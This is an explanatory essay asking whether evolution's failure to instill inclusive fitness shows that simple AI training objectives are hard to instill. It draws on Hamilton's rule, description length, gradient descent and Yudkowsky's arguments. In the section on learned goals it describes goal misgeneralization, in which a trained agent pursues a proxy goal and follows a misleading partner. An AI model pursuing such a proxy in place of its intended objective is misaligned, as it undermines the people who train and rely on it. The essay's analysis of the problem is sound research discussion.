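# Inclusive fitness as a simple objective that natural selection failed to instill

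## Background on inclusive fitness, description length and AI training

In evolutionary biology, inclusive fitness measures how much an individual contributes to the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) introduced the term in a mathematical account of how helpful behaviour could evolve. Many biologists have since treated inclusive fitness as what organisms appear designed to maximize.

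Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of the genes responsible for it, a criterion that fits on one line. Animals do not seem to pursue it. They look for food, warmth, mates and rank, often even where doing so does nothing for their genes. Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964) cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's finding that herring gulls will brood the crudest substitute for an egg if it has certain features of shape and colour.

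Some writers on AI argue that if natural selection worked on one simple criterion for so long and still produced creatures that want other things, then training an AI system on a simple objective may not produce a system that wants that objective either. The argument assumes some connection between how briefly a target can be described and how hard it is to get a system to adopt it. Judging that assumption requires some biology, a way to measure simplicity, and an account of how engineers train AI systems.

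### Selection, genes and relatedness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring, and many genes exist in several variants. In natural selection, a variant becomes more common from one generation to the next because its carriers leave more offspring than carriers of other variants. Fitness, in the older sense, is the number of offspring an individual raises to adulthood.

Fitness in this sense leaves some behaviour unexplained. In *The philosophy of social evolution*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a Brazilian ant species, *Forelius pusillus*, in which a few workers seal the nest from the outside every evening. The seal protects the colony from predators, but the workers left outside die in the cold. If only an individual's own offspring counted, a variant that inclines its carriers to do this ought to disappear.

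Hamilton's solution began with parental care, which nobody found puzzling. A genetic variant that makes a parent feed its young can spread because each of the young has a 50% chance of carrying the same variant. A full sibling has the same chance of carrying it, so a variant that makes an animal help its siblings can spread in the same way.

Relatedness, written r, measures this closeness. In simple cases, it is the chance that a given gene in one individual is also present in a relative because both inherited it from a common ancestor. This chance is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, set the scale so that an individual's relatedness is 1 to itself and 0 to a random member of the population.

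Help given to random strangers counts as zero, even though any two members of a species share most of their DNA, because selection depends on changes in the proportions of gene variants. Such help adds copies of every variant in the ratio already present in the population, so no variant becomes relatively more common. Hamilton called this part of an individual's influence the "diluting effect". It affects how fast gene frequencies change, but not the direction.

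### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's result, which biologists now call Hamilton's rule, is that selection favours a helpful behaviour when

rb > c

where b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has because of the help, c is the number of offspring that the helper forgoes, and r is the relatedness between them.

If an animal can give its full sibling three extra offspring by forgoing one of its own, then r = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1. Selection favours helping because rb is 1.5, which exceeds c. Counting copies of a rare variant that causes the helping gives the same answer. The forgone offspring would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the variant, so helping loses half a copy on average. The sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the variant and, if it does, a one-half chance of passing it to each of the three extra offspring. The average gain is therefore 3 × ½ × ½, or three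 quarters of a copy, which is more than the loss.

If the recipient were a half-sibling, rb would be 0.75 and selection would oppose the same act. In general, the benefit must exceed 1/r times the cost. Hamilton wrote that in the world of his model nobody would die for any single person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. Relatedness also limits selfishness. An individual will evolve to take from a sibling only if it can use at least half of what it takes.

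The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had described the core of this idea in 1955, in a passage that Birch reprints. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of death. If the child is the rescuer's own, or a sibling, the population gains five copies of the gene for every one lost. Haldane added that he had twice pulled people out of the water and had no time for such sums, and that Palaeolithic people did not do them either. The rule describes which behaviour spreads, whether or not any animal knows or cares about r, b and c.

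### Inclusive fitness

Hamilton's rule concerns a single behaviour, and inclusive fitness extends the same accounting to everything an individual does. Hamilton defined it in two steps. The first, which people tend to forget, takes the number of adult offspring an individual produces and removes the effects of its social surroundings, both harmful and helpful. The second adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' numbers of offspring, each multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour.

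Suppose two sisters would each raise two offspring without help, but one raises one fewer so that the other can raise three more. The helper's inclusive fitness is her original two, minus the one she gave up, plus half of the three she made possible, which is 2.5. Her sister now has five offspring, but three of them exist because of the helper, so her inclusive fitness remains 2. The helper's gain of 0.5 equals rb − c.

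Inclusive fitness strips out the help an individual receives from others to avoid counting help twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate the error with a genetic variant that makes each carrier give up c offspring so that its full siblings gain b offspring in total. Carriers tend to have siblings who are also carriers, so a carrier receives help worth ½b on average. Adding this to the relatedness-weighted help the carrier gives, minus the offspring it gives up, yields ½b − c + ½b = b − c, which implies that the variant spreads whenever b > c. Population genetics gives a stricter condition, ½b > c. If b = 1.5 and c = 1, the double count predicts that the variant spreads when it actually declines. Levin and Grafen warn against the same mistake, which they call the "simple-weighted sum".

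They leave out the help an individual receives because an animal can control what it does to others but not what others do to it. A quantity that depends on other animals' genes is therefore a poor candidate for what an animal's own behaviour looks designed to maximize.

It is less obvious how much of the help or harm from others to strip out. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, reads the definition so strictly that an ant queen's larvae count towards the inclusive fitness of the workers who rear them and not towards the queen's. Wild and West remove only the help or harm that differs from what the average member of the population receives, since what everyone receives gives nobody an advantage. Biologists still dispute how generally the definition works and whether selection maximizes inclusive fitness.

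Hamilton claimed that selection tends to produce behaviour in which "each organism appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" leaves open what the organism is actually trying to do. A bird that feeds any open mouth in its nest would behave the same way as a bird that calculated its genetic interests, as long as the nest held only its own chicks.

### Description length

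A criterion is simple in one sense if it can be stated briefly, and the theory of computation measures the brevity of a description by the length of the shortest program that prints the thing described. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another comes from 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than that string can print it, and the shortest one is essentially the command "print" followed by the digits.

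The description length of a string, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. The patterned string has a small description length and the coin-toss string has one close to 10,000 bits, though the exact figures depend on the programming language. Partly regular strings fall in between. If zeros are about four times as common as ones but the order is otherwise random, a program can use the imbalance to save a fixed fraction of the length.

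A short description can be hard to find. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can generate any number of them. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. Description length measures how much one has to write to specify a thing, and leaves out the work of finding that description.

The measure can be applied to goals as well as strings if we treat a goal as a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a score. In the two-sibling case, the program would multiply b by r and subtract c. It would also need a way to recognise a sibling and an offspring in whatever data it receives.

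### Gradient descent, training objectives and learned goals

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers choose a training objective, which scores what the network does, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the scores are good. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

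A model with one parameter can show the steps. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w, which starts at 1, and the training data contains one example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The model outputs 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16, so raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A large network goes through the same cycle with billions of parameters at once. The objective is outside the network, in the code that computes the error.

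In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and the score is a reward, so the adjustments make actions that led to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained this way to navigate a simulated landscape of coloured spheres. It earned a reward for each sphere it visited in the correct order and a penalty for each wrong one. The order changed from one episode to the next, and the agent began each episode without that information. During training, it shared the landscape with an expert bot that always took the correct route. The trained agent followed the expert and usually got the order right at the first attempt.

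The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, even though it could observe its own past reward. It avoided the obstacles as skillfully as before, but it collected penalties and ended up with less reward than if it had stood still.

The training objective here was to visit the spheres in the correct order. The learned goal, which is what the trained system pursues, was to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues attribute goals based on behaviour alone. They ask what task the system's behaviour would accomplish well, and make no claim about an inner representation or a desire. They also distinguish this failure from a loss of capability. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and pursued no recognisable goal. With the misleading partner, it kept its skills but used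 them to pursue the wrong goal, which is what they mean by goal misgeneralization.

Following the partner was a proxy, something that promoted the training objective under past conditions but was not identical to it. As long as the partner was an expert, an agent that followed and an agent that cared about the order would have earned much the same reward, so the scores did little to steer gradient descent toward one or the other. Shah and colleagues note that the outcome in such cases depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. The difference appeared only under a distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which the system was trained and those in which it acts.

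The same terms apply loosely to evolution. The training objective is the criterion that biologists attribute to selection, and the learned goal is whatever the animal pursues, including drives it inherits rather than learns. To instill an objective is to produce a system whose learned goal is that objective, in new conditions as well as old ones. For a herring gull, an object of the right shape and colour in the nest is a proxy for its own egg. Hamilton found it unsurprising that gulls are so undiscerning, because eggs do not move between nests. Gulls are more selective about chicks, which do stray. They accept strange chicks for two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week. Noddies, tropical terns that nest in trees, do not recognise their own young at any age.

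## Setting out the argument so that it can fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list, published in 2022, of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. In item 16, he claims that training an AI very hard on an exact loss function (a training objective expressed as an error to reduce) does not thereby give the AI that objective as a goal it keeps pursuing in new conditions. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, although selection shaped them with "a very exact, very simple loss function".

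He describes this as the only case we know about, and he expects it to happen again because a limited search finds systems that score well for some other reason before it finds systems that aim at the score itself. He draws a fairly narrow conclusion in item 16, which he uses against proposals that assume optimizing on a simple concept yields "perfect inner alignment on that concept", meaning a system whose learned goal is exactly that concept.

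Items 21 and 22 explain why Yudkowsky expects a system's abilities to carry over to new conditions better than its goals do. When a learner has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and the optimizing process is pushed to correct it. A wrong goal gets no such correction if it leads to the same behaviour as the right one in every training situation. Hominids' abilities therefore extended as far as landing on the Moon, while their goals stopped tracking fitness. Item 15 places this break long after the invention of farming. Yudkowsky also thinks that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why it works on problems far from those that produced it. He denies that alignment has a comparable core, especially one that gradient descent could find more easily than selection could have found the desire for fitness.

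Simplicity helps in item 22 but not in item 16. Both can be true if a short description helps only when errors push the learner towards the target. The feedback would then matter more than the length of the description. Failed predictions push a learner towards better reasoning, but once an animal eats, mates and feeds its young, very little pushes it further, towards wanting fitness itself.

### The 2025 restatement

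Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts it, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often. This selected for a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for calories, and people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what helped them became a big one after a "technological upgrade".

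An online supplement to the chapter, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to …*, adds the example of an AI robot that engineers successfully train to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, but it might equally like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. All of these motives produce a red barn, but they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

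The book relies less on the simplicity of fitness than item 16 does. Another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares a real squirrel, which hoards nuts by instinct, with an imaginary one that hoards them to pass on its genes. The imaginary squirrel would need a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and the links between them. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before any such brain existed. In this account, the obstacle is the elaborate brain an animal needs to hold the goal, even if the goal can be stated in one line.

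Yudkowsky and Soares also need more than the evolutionary case to reach the conclusion in their title. That case is meant to show that training shapes preferences in complicated ways that engineers do not understand. They then argue that some of the resulting problems will stay hidden until it is too late, and they grant that our situation would be different if all the problems were visible early and easy to fix. A reader could accept everything they write about sugar and still reject the claim that some problems will stay hidden.

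### Four premises

Stated as an argument about simple objectives, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Inclusive fitness is a simple objective, in the sense that it has a short description.
2. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive fitness and for nothing else.
3. The organisms that selection produced do not pursue inclusive fitness, at least outside the conditions that shaped them.
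4. Whatever caused this miss will also operate when engineers train AI systems.

Each of the argument's claims could be false. The claim that inclusive fitness is simple, for example, would be false if a program needed a lot of code to recognise offspring and relatives.

The claim that selection had one objective is weaker than it looks, and even its defenders qualify it. The squirrel supplement refers to the "single, unified objective" of passing on our genes, but adds in a footnote on the same page that natural selection "is not a particularly simple or unified process".

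In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist raises a sharper objection, that fitness can simply mean whatever got selected. We would normally say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, but under this definition the farmer breeds them for fitness, as does every other breeder, whatever their aim. If we describe nature the way we normally describe the farmer, selection optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, make allies and avoid disease. People do want to do most of those things, so the gap between the training objective and the learned goal shrinks.

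It is also easy to misidentify what a selection process rewards. The pessimist in the dialogue mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in their coop, and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The breeders wanted more eggs, but their procedure rewarded hens for laying more than their neighbours, which a hen can do by bullying them. Describing evolution as a search for fitness maximizers might involve a similar mistake.

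*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that selection missed its objective. It measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans, and by that measure our species is an enormous success. The fear about AI is that the outcome will be worth nothing to humanity, and selection's outcome with humans was not a failure of that kind. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the human case as a total failure, but it does not address the premise as stated, which is about what organisms pursue. An animal that wants only food, sex and healthy young can leave many copies of its genes, as long as those things still lead to descendants.

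The premise that organisms do not pursue fitness is true of most species simply because they cannot understand what fitness is. A squirrel has no concept of a gene, so it cannot want to spread its genes. Humans are a better test because they can understand that selection produced them and what it favoured, and still not care. A claim about AI systems that understand their own training objective therefore has to rest on evidence from a single species, humans.

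The last premise requires that whatever caused natural selection to fail also applies to gradient descent. Selection could have failed for many reasons. If the cause was peculiar to selection, for instance that it acts on genomes and cannot correct a single decision in a brain, then the failure has little to do with gradient descent. If the cause was that several goals fitted the past equally well, as with the barn painter, gradient descent could easily fail in the same way.

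### Why difficulty might grow with length

Other writers who are pessimistic about AI start from the idea that goals with longer descriptions are harder to instill. Joe Rogero defends this idea in *Good is a smaller target than smart* (3 October 2025), part of his sequence *Against Muddling Through*. He suggests that the difficulty of getting a specific concept into an AI probably scales with the concept's algorithmic complexity, or description length.

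Rogero compares the complexity of competence with that of human values. The general recipe for competence is to search the possible actions for the one that best promotes some goal, and take it. This recipe is short, even if running it well in the real world takes a huge brain or network. He doubts that anyone could compress his own values into a handful of pages. He concludes that making a mind good takes more work than making it smart, although he treats this as a background assumption rather than his central argument. He adds that the claim applies to hitting one particular complicated target, since getting something complicated is easy if it doesn't matter what.

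*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the same connection. It acknowledges that building a nice AI "might not be especially hard" if the right goal were scarcely longer than an instruction to make diamonds. The article is mainly about programmers who write a goal by hand, for whom length clearly matters because a longer goal gives them more to write and more to get wrong.

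The article also says that length could matter in training, because a longer description has more parts that the training examples could fail to settle. Suppose an exact description of a worthwhile life takes 1,000 bytes. The examples have to contain evidence about every byte, but they may leave 50 of them undetermined. A system that gets the other 950 right might still achieve none of the value, for example if the missing part was that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy the life.

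The link between length and difficulty is exact for one kind of search, in which a computer tries every program in order of length until one fits the training data. Each extra bit roughly doubles the number of programs the computer may have to try, from about two million binary programs of up to 20 bits to about two trillion of up to 40 bits. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* accepts that short targets do well under such a search. He guesses that if it looked for a program that does remainder arithmetic correctly on all numbers up to some enormous limit, the shortest one would also work above the limit.

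Natural selection makes small changes to existing animals, so a short program far from any existing brain could be harder to reach than a long one nearby. Even when the target is short, the data can leave a crucial question open, such as whether an animal should want offspring or the things that led to them.

Rogero's premise also leaves open whether human values would take a long description to specify for a modern AI. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept for AI systems, one participant claims that leading language models came to understand what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If so, the rest of the description might be short, because the model already has the hard part. But people can read about fitness and understand it without wanting to maximize it, and a model might likewise understand goodness without aiming for it.

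### What one missed target establishes

If Rogero is right about length, fitness should have been one of the easier goals to instill, and selection's failure to instill it needs explaining. People draw at least three conclusions from that failure. One is that a simple target may still be hard to instill. A stronger one is that a target's length does not predict its difficulty at all. A third is that if even a simple target was too hard, a complex one must be harder still.

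The evolutionary case supports only the claim that simple targets are not guaranteed to be easy to instill. Similarly, if somebody takes a month to read a 50-page book, we learn that short books are not always quick to read. This doesn't show that page count is useless for predicting reading time, since most short books might still be quick, or that a 500-page book would take longer. To find out how length relates to reading time, we would need books of several lengths, but the evolutionary case has only one target.

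The conclusion that complex targets are harder still depends on Rogero's premise that goals get harder to instill as they get more complex, and that premise needs separate support. We can infer that a weightlifter who cannot lift 50 kilos cannot lift 100 because we already know that heavier things are harder to lift. The conclusion about goals is tempting because it sounds like the same inference. But a selection process that missed a simple target because no brain could represent it might do better with a more complex target made of sights and smells.

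Yudkowsky believes that complex objectives are harder to instill. Item 24 of *AGI Ruin* describes our real values as too "weird and complicated" to teach an AI on the first try. This is consistent with item 16, since simple objectives can be hard to instill and complex ones even harder. But anyone who concludes from evolution that the length of an objective's description has no bearing on how hard it is to instill can't also argue that human values are hard to instill because they are complex.

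This is why pessimists and their critics can both use the same case. A pessimist can argue that engineers who hope for safety because their objective is simple should remember that simplicity was not enough for natural selection to instill its own. A critic can answer that if simplicity helped selection so little, complexity may not be what makes a goal hard to instill, and the complexity of human values is then a weaker reason for despair.

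The two characters in *The Standard Analogy* agree on most of the facts. When the pessimist attacks the idea that a trained system will simply want what its trainers rewarded, the optimist agrees that it is "a really dumb idea". She thinks natural selection failed to instill its objective because it supplied so little information, only which genes spread, whereas AI developers can supply billions of examples of what they want. She also thinks that aliens watching our ancestors could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. She concludes that we should study which training produces which goals, and the simplicity of the objective plays little part in her argument.

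### How far one miss should move a belief

A single miss can be evidence about length, though inconclusive. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the miss was under each view. The following probabilities of a miss are invented for illustration and give both views the same average difficulty.

| View | Short target | Long target |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty tracks length | 0.3 | 0.9 |
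| Difficulty does not depend on length | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two views are equally likely, and then learns that selection missed a short target. Bayes' rule is to multiply the initial probability of each view by the probability it gave to what happened, and then rescale so that the results add up to 1. For the view that difficulty tracks length, this gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. For the other view, it gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The new probability that difficulty tracks length is

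0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30) = 1/3

Belief falls from one half to one third, which is a real change but far from a refutation.

With the same numbers, missing a simple target slightly lowers this person's estimate of the chance of missing a complex one, from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 to ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.70, because the miss weakens the main reason for thinking complex targets especially hard. This result depends on holding the average difficulty fixed. Someone who was unsure whether goals are hard to instill in general could reasonably take the miss as a sign that they are, and become more worried about all targets, simple or complex.

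The update disappears if selection would have struggled to instill any abstract goal. Perhaps it had a 0.9 probability of missing any goal that an animal cannot see, smell or taste, however short or long the goal's description. Both views then predict the miss equally well, so the calculation becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) and belief stays at one half.

Suppose there is an even chance that selection had this blanket weakness, and that the figures in the table apply if it did not. The probability of a miss is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 if difficulty tracks length, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 if it does not. Belief that difficulty tracks length falls only to 0.60 / 1.35, or about 44%. The more the miss was due to the limits of animal brains, the less evidence it provides about whether short goals are easier to instill than long ones.

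## Measuring how long a description of fitness is

"rb > c" is four symbols long, but readers can understand it only if they already know what r, b and c mean. The premise that inclusive fitness has a short description is therefore incomplete until we say which language the description is in. Similarly, the shortest program for a task may take 50 characters in one programming language and 500 in another. The language or machine we use to measure description length is called the reference language.

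### How much the choice of language matters

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a number C such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in A, and K_B(x) is the length of the shortest one in B. C depends on the two languages but is the same for every x.

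*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example. To turn the shortest Python program for x into a LISP program, we can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put the Python program after it. The shortest LISP program is then no longer than the Python program plus the interpreter. The same method works in the other direction, with a LISP interpreter written in Python, so the lengths of the two shortest programs differ by at most C, the length of the longer interpreter.

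If C is 10,000 bits and x has a description length of a billion bits, the two languages agree to within a thousandth of one per cent. If x has a description length of 200 bits, the constant can be much larger than the description length itself. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that C can be arbitrarily large. This is a problem for fitness, because the argument depends on its supposedly short description.

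Somebody who wants a target to look simple can even design a language for it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to do this by taking an ordinary language and adding a rule that one very short program runs the long program for the chosen string. The paper also describes a machine that prints a row of zeros so rarely that, measured on that machine, the row is more complex than any other string of the same length.

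Most people would call these languages rigged. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reprints a remark in which Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, guessed that estimates from reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. However, the theorem gives no test of which languages are reasonable.

To say that fitness is a simpler target than human values is to compare the lengths of two descriptions, and changing the language they are written in can reverse the result. Suppose that in language A, fitness takes 300 bits to describe and some other target takes 2,000, and that a translator between languages A and B takes 1,000 bits in each direction. In language B, fitness could then take as many as 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 bits and the other target as few as 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, which would make fitness the more complex of the two.

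The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap is larger than the combined length of the two translators, which is 2,000 bits here. The gap in the example is 1,700 bits, so the order can change. If the other target took 5,000 bits in A, it would take at least 4,000 in B, and fitness would still be simpler.

Rogero doubts that his values would fit in a handful of pages, which suggests that describing them would take well over ten thousand bits. Fitness would be simpler than his values in every reasonable language if those languages differed by only hundreds of bits, but a translator between a biologist's vocabulary and what genes can specify would surely take far more than that.

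### Fitness for a biologist and for a genome

Fitness has a short description in the language of population genetics. A biologist simulating a population can give each organism a row in a table that lists its parents and offspring. A few lines of code can then calculate r by tracing parents. The biologist can find b and c by running the simulation with and without the helpful act and comparing the numbers of offspring. The program for inclusive fitness is short because the table already contains everything it refers to.

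Genes specify proteins and influence when and where cells make them. Through these proteins, genes affect how tissues grow, which neurons connect, and how strongly an animal responds to a taste or a shape. A liking for sugar is fairly easy to specify this way. The tongue needs a receptor protein that binds sugar, and nerves need to connect it to circuits that encourage eating. A desire for grandchildren would be harder to specify, because there is no receptor that detects grandchildren as directly as a taste receptor detects sugar.

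To make an animal pursue inclusive fitness, a genome would first have to build several other things. The animal would need to tell full siblings from half-siblings, because Hamilton's rule can favour helping one and not the other. It would need to know which young are its own, which is hard for fathers in many species. Since b and c compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, it would need to model the world well enough to predict the alternative. It would also have to care about offspring that may reach adulthood only after it dies.

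We can think of the brain machinery needed to understand population genetics as the translator in the invariance theorem. Once a genome builds that machinery, the formula for fitness adds almost nothing, so the length of a description of fitness depends on what the learner already represents. A gull's genome builds no such machinery. The theorem may not apply to gulls, because it covers only languages that can express any computation. If the brains a gull's genome could build can't perform every computation, some goals may have no description in the genome's language.

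If fitness has a long description in the language of mutations, then the evolutionary case is an example of selection missing a long target rather than a short one, which is what we would expect if long targets are harder to instill. However, nobody has measured the length of that description, and the reasoning could be circular. If we choose the language after seeing which targets selection missed, we can always find one in which those targets are long. A fair test would fix the language first and then compare several targets.

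The size of the human genome does not settle the question either. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which takes one of four forms and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. This could be read as too little to specify a brain's goals in any detail, or as plenty for a one-line formula.

Both conclusions are premature. The 775-megabyte figure is only an upper limit on what the DNA can hold. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and the rest has to build bones and livers as well as drives. A population genetics textbook would fit easily, at about a megabyte, but would do nothing there because no cell can read it. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo similarly argues in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* that DNA makes no sense outside a cell, an organism and an ecosystem. In terms of description length, the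 cell and its surroundings are part of the reference language and supply information that the 775 megabytes leave out.

### A short objective can require a long policy

An objective scores outcomes, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Even in a fixed language, their descriptions can differ greatly in length.

With unlimited computing time, the best policy never needs a description much longer than the problem it solves. We can describe it as whatever we would get by listing every possible policy, simulating each one in the environment, and keeping the one that scores highest. This gives

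K(best policy) ≤ K(objective) + K(environment) + K(search procedure) + a constant

and the search procedure takes only a few lines. Dingle, in *Fitness, Optima, and Simplicity*, a 2022 preprint without peer review, applies this reasoning to the shapes of organisms. "The optimal shape for function f" is already a description of that shape, so if f is simple, the best shape must be simple too. One of his examples is the branching of lungs, a repetitive pattern that provides a large surface area and wastes little energy.

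The best policy can need a long description even if the objective has a short one, because the policy has to suit the environment. How many descendants an animal leaves depends on which berries are poisonous and which shadows belong to hawks, but the formula for fitness doesn't include those facts. Dingle gives the example of an RNA molecule that has to bind to one other specific molecule, so its best shape is complicated because the other molecule's shape is. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025), a mathematical model of selection, defines the complexity of an environment as the complexity of the response an organism needs to thrive in it.

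The search also takes time, which ordinary description length ignores. In chess, one sentence defines checkmate: the king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. For positions with up to seven pieces, programmers have computed the result of perfect play by working backwards from checkmates one move at a time. The program that does this is short, but the tables it produces take up from under 20 to about 140 terabytes, depending on the format.

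The tables have a small description length because the short program generates them. A player at the board can't memorize the tables or run the program, so players rely on rules of thumb, such as putting a rook behind a passed pawn. Nobody has solved the full game.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a measure that counts time as well as length. As *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it, in essence,

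Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time)

A 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 20 + 20 = 40. A 30-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps also scores 40 (30 + 10). Doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit to the program.

The logarithm comes from universal search, which runs all programs side by side. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that a program of length l gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. If it needs t steps on its own, it finishes after the whole search has taken about 2^l × t steps, whose logarithm is l + log₂ t. Kt therefore measures the work needed to find an answer as well as to describe it. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a text from 1984, Levin states that trying candidates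 in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, though in practice that factor is enormous.

Kt still understates the difficulty for a brain. Chess has about 10^44 legal positions, or about 2^146, so Kt adds only 146 bits for the running time of a program that visits each position once. At a billion billion positions per second, that program would take hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. Animals have to act in limited time, so a stricter measure fixes the time limit in advance and considers only programs that finish within it. A limit of one second excludes the short search program. The shortest program that always finds the best move in time might be a gigantic table, which is too big to fit in a brain.

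The difficulty of finding the best policy explains why animals use rules of thumb, but not why they don't want fitness. Chess players can't calculate perfect play either, and they still want checkmate. They can have that goal because they recognize checkmate, which lets them notice when a rule of thumb is leading them away from it. An animal has no comparable way to tell that its inclusive fitness has gone up. Building something that can recognize fitness is therefore a bigger obstacle to instilling it as a goal than finding the best policy.

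### Simplicity bias in evolution

Selection can only act on the variants that mutation supplies, and mutation might supply simple ones more often. Kamaludin Dingle, Ard Louis and their colleagues have tested this idea for years by studying genotype–phenotype maps, the rules that turn genetic instructions (a genotype) into a physical result (a phenotype).

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the idea with a monkey typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, its chance of typing a particular sequence of 1,000 digits is 1 in M^1000. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the 1,000 digits 010101… by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, and its chance of doing that is 1 in M^21. Mutations change instructions for building a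 body, so they might favour simple results in the same way.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this into a bound. Running every genotype through the map gives P(x), the fraction of genotypes that produce phenotype x. A standard method then gives each phenotype x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so more common phenotypes get shorter codewords. If one genotype in 8 produces x, x's codeword has 4 bits, and if only one in 1,024 does, it has 11. Anyone who has the map can work out x from its codeword, so the codeword is a description of x, and common phenotypes always have short descriptions.

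Turned around, this means that a complex phenotype must be rare. In the form that the researchers test,

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

where K̃(x) estimates the complexity of x, usually from how well a compression program can shrink it, and a and b are constants for the map. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of about 1,000.

The bound requires many phenotypes and far more genotypes than phenotypes. The map from genotypes to phenotypes must be nonlinear, and it must be simple, so that complexity in the result doesn't come from the map. It also shouldn't produce many results that are simple but look complex to a compression program, like the digits of π.

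The bound is only an upper limit on how common a phenotype can be, so it rules out phenotypes that are both complex and common but allows simple ones to be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* links simple but rare results to unusually simple genotypes, of which there are few. So even if fitness had a short description in the right language, the bound would not imply that mutations are likely to produce an animal that pursues it. At most, the bound supports the pessimists' belief that complex targets are hard to reach.

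### What the experiments found

In 2018, Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on models of RNA folding, daily rhythms in cells, plant growth and financial trading, and it held well in all of them. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds by bonding to itself. For chains of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the possible folds accounted for half of all sequences. A map that multiplied its input by a large table of random numbers also strongly favoured some results, but not the simple ones. The table contained far more information than any input, so the map itself was not simple.

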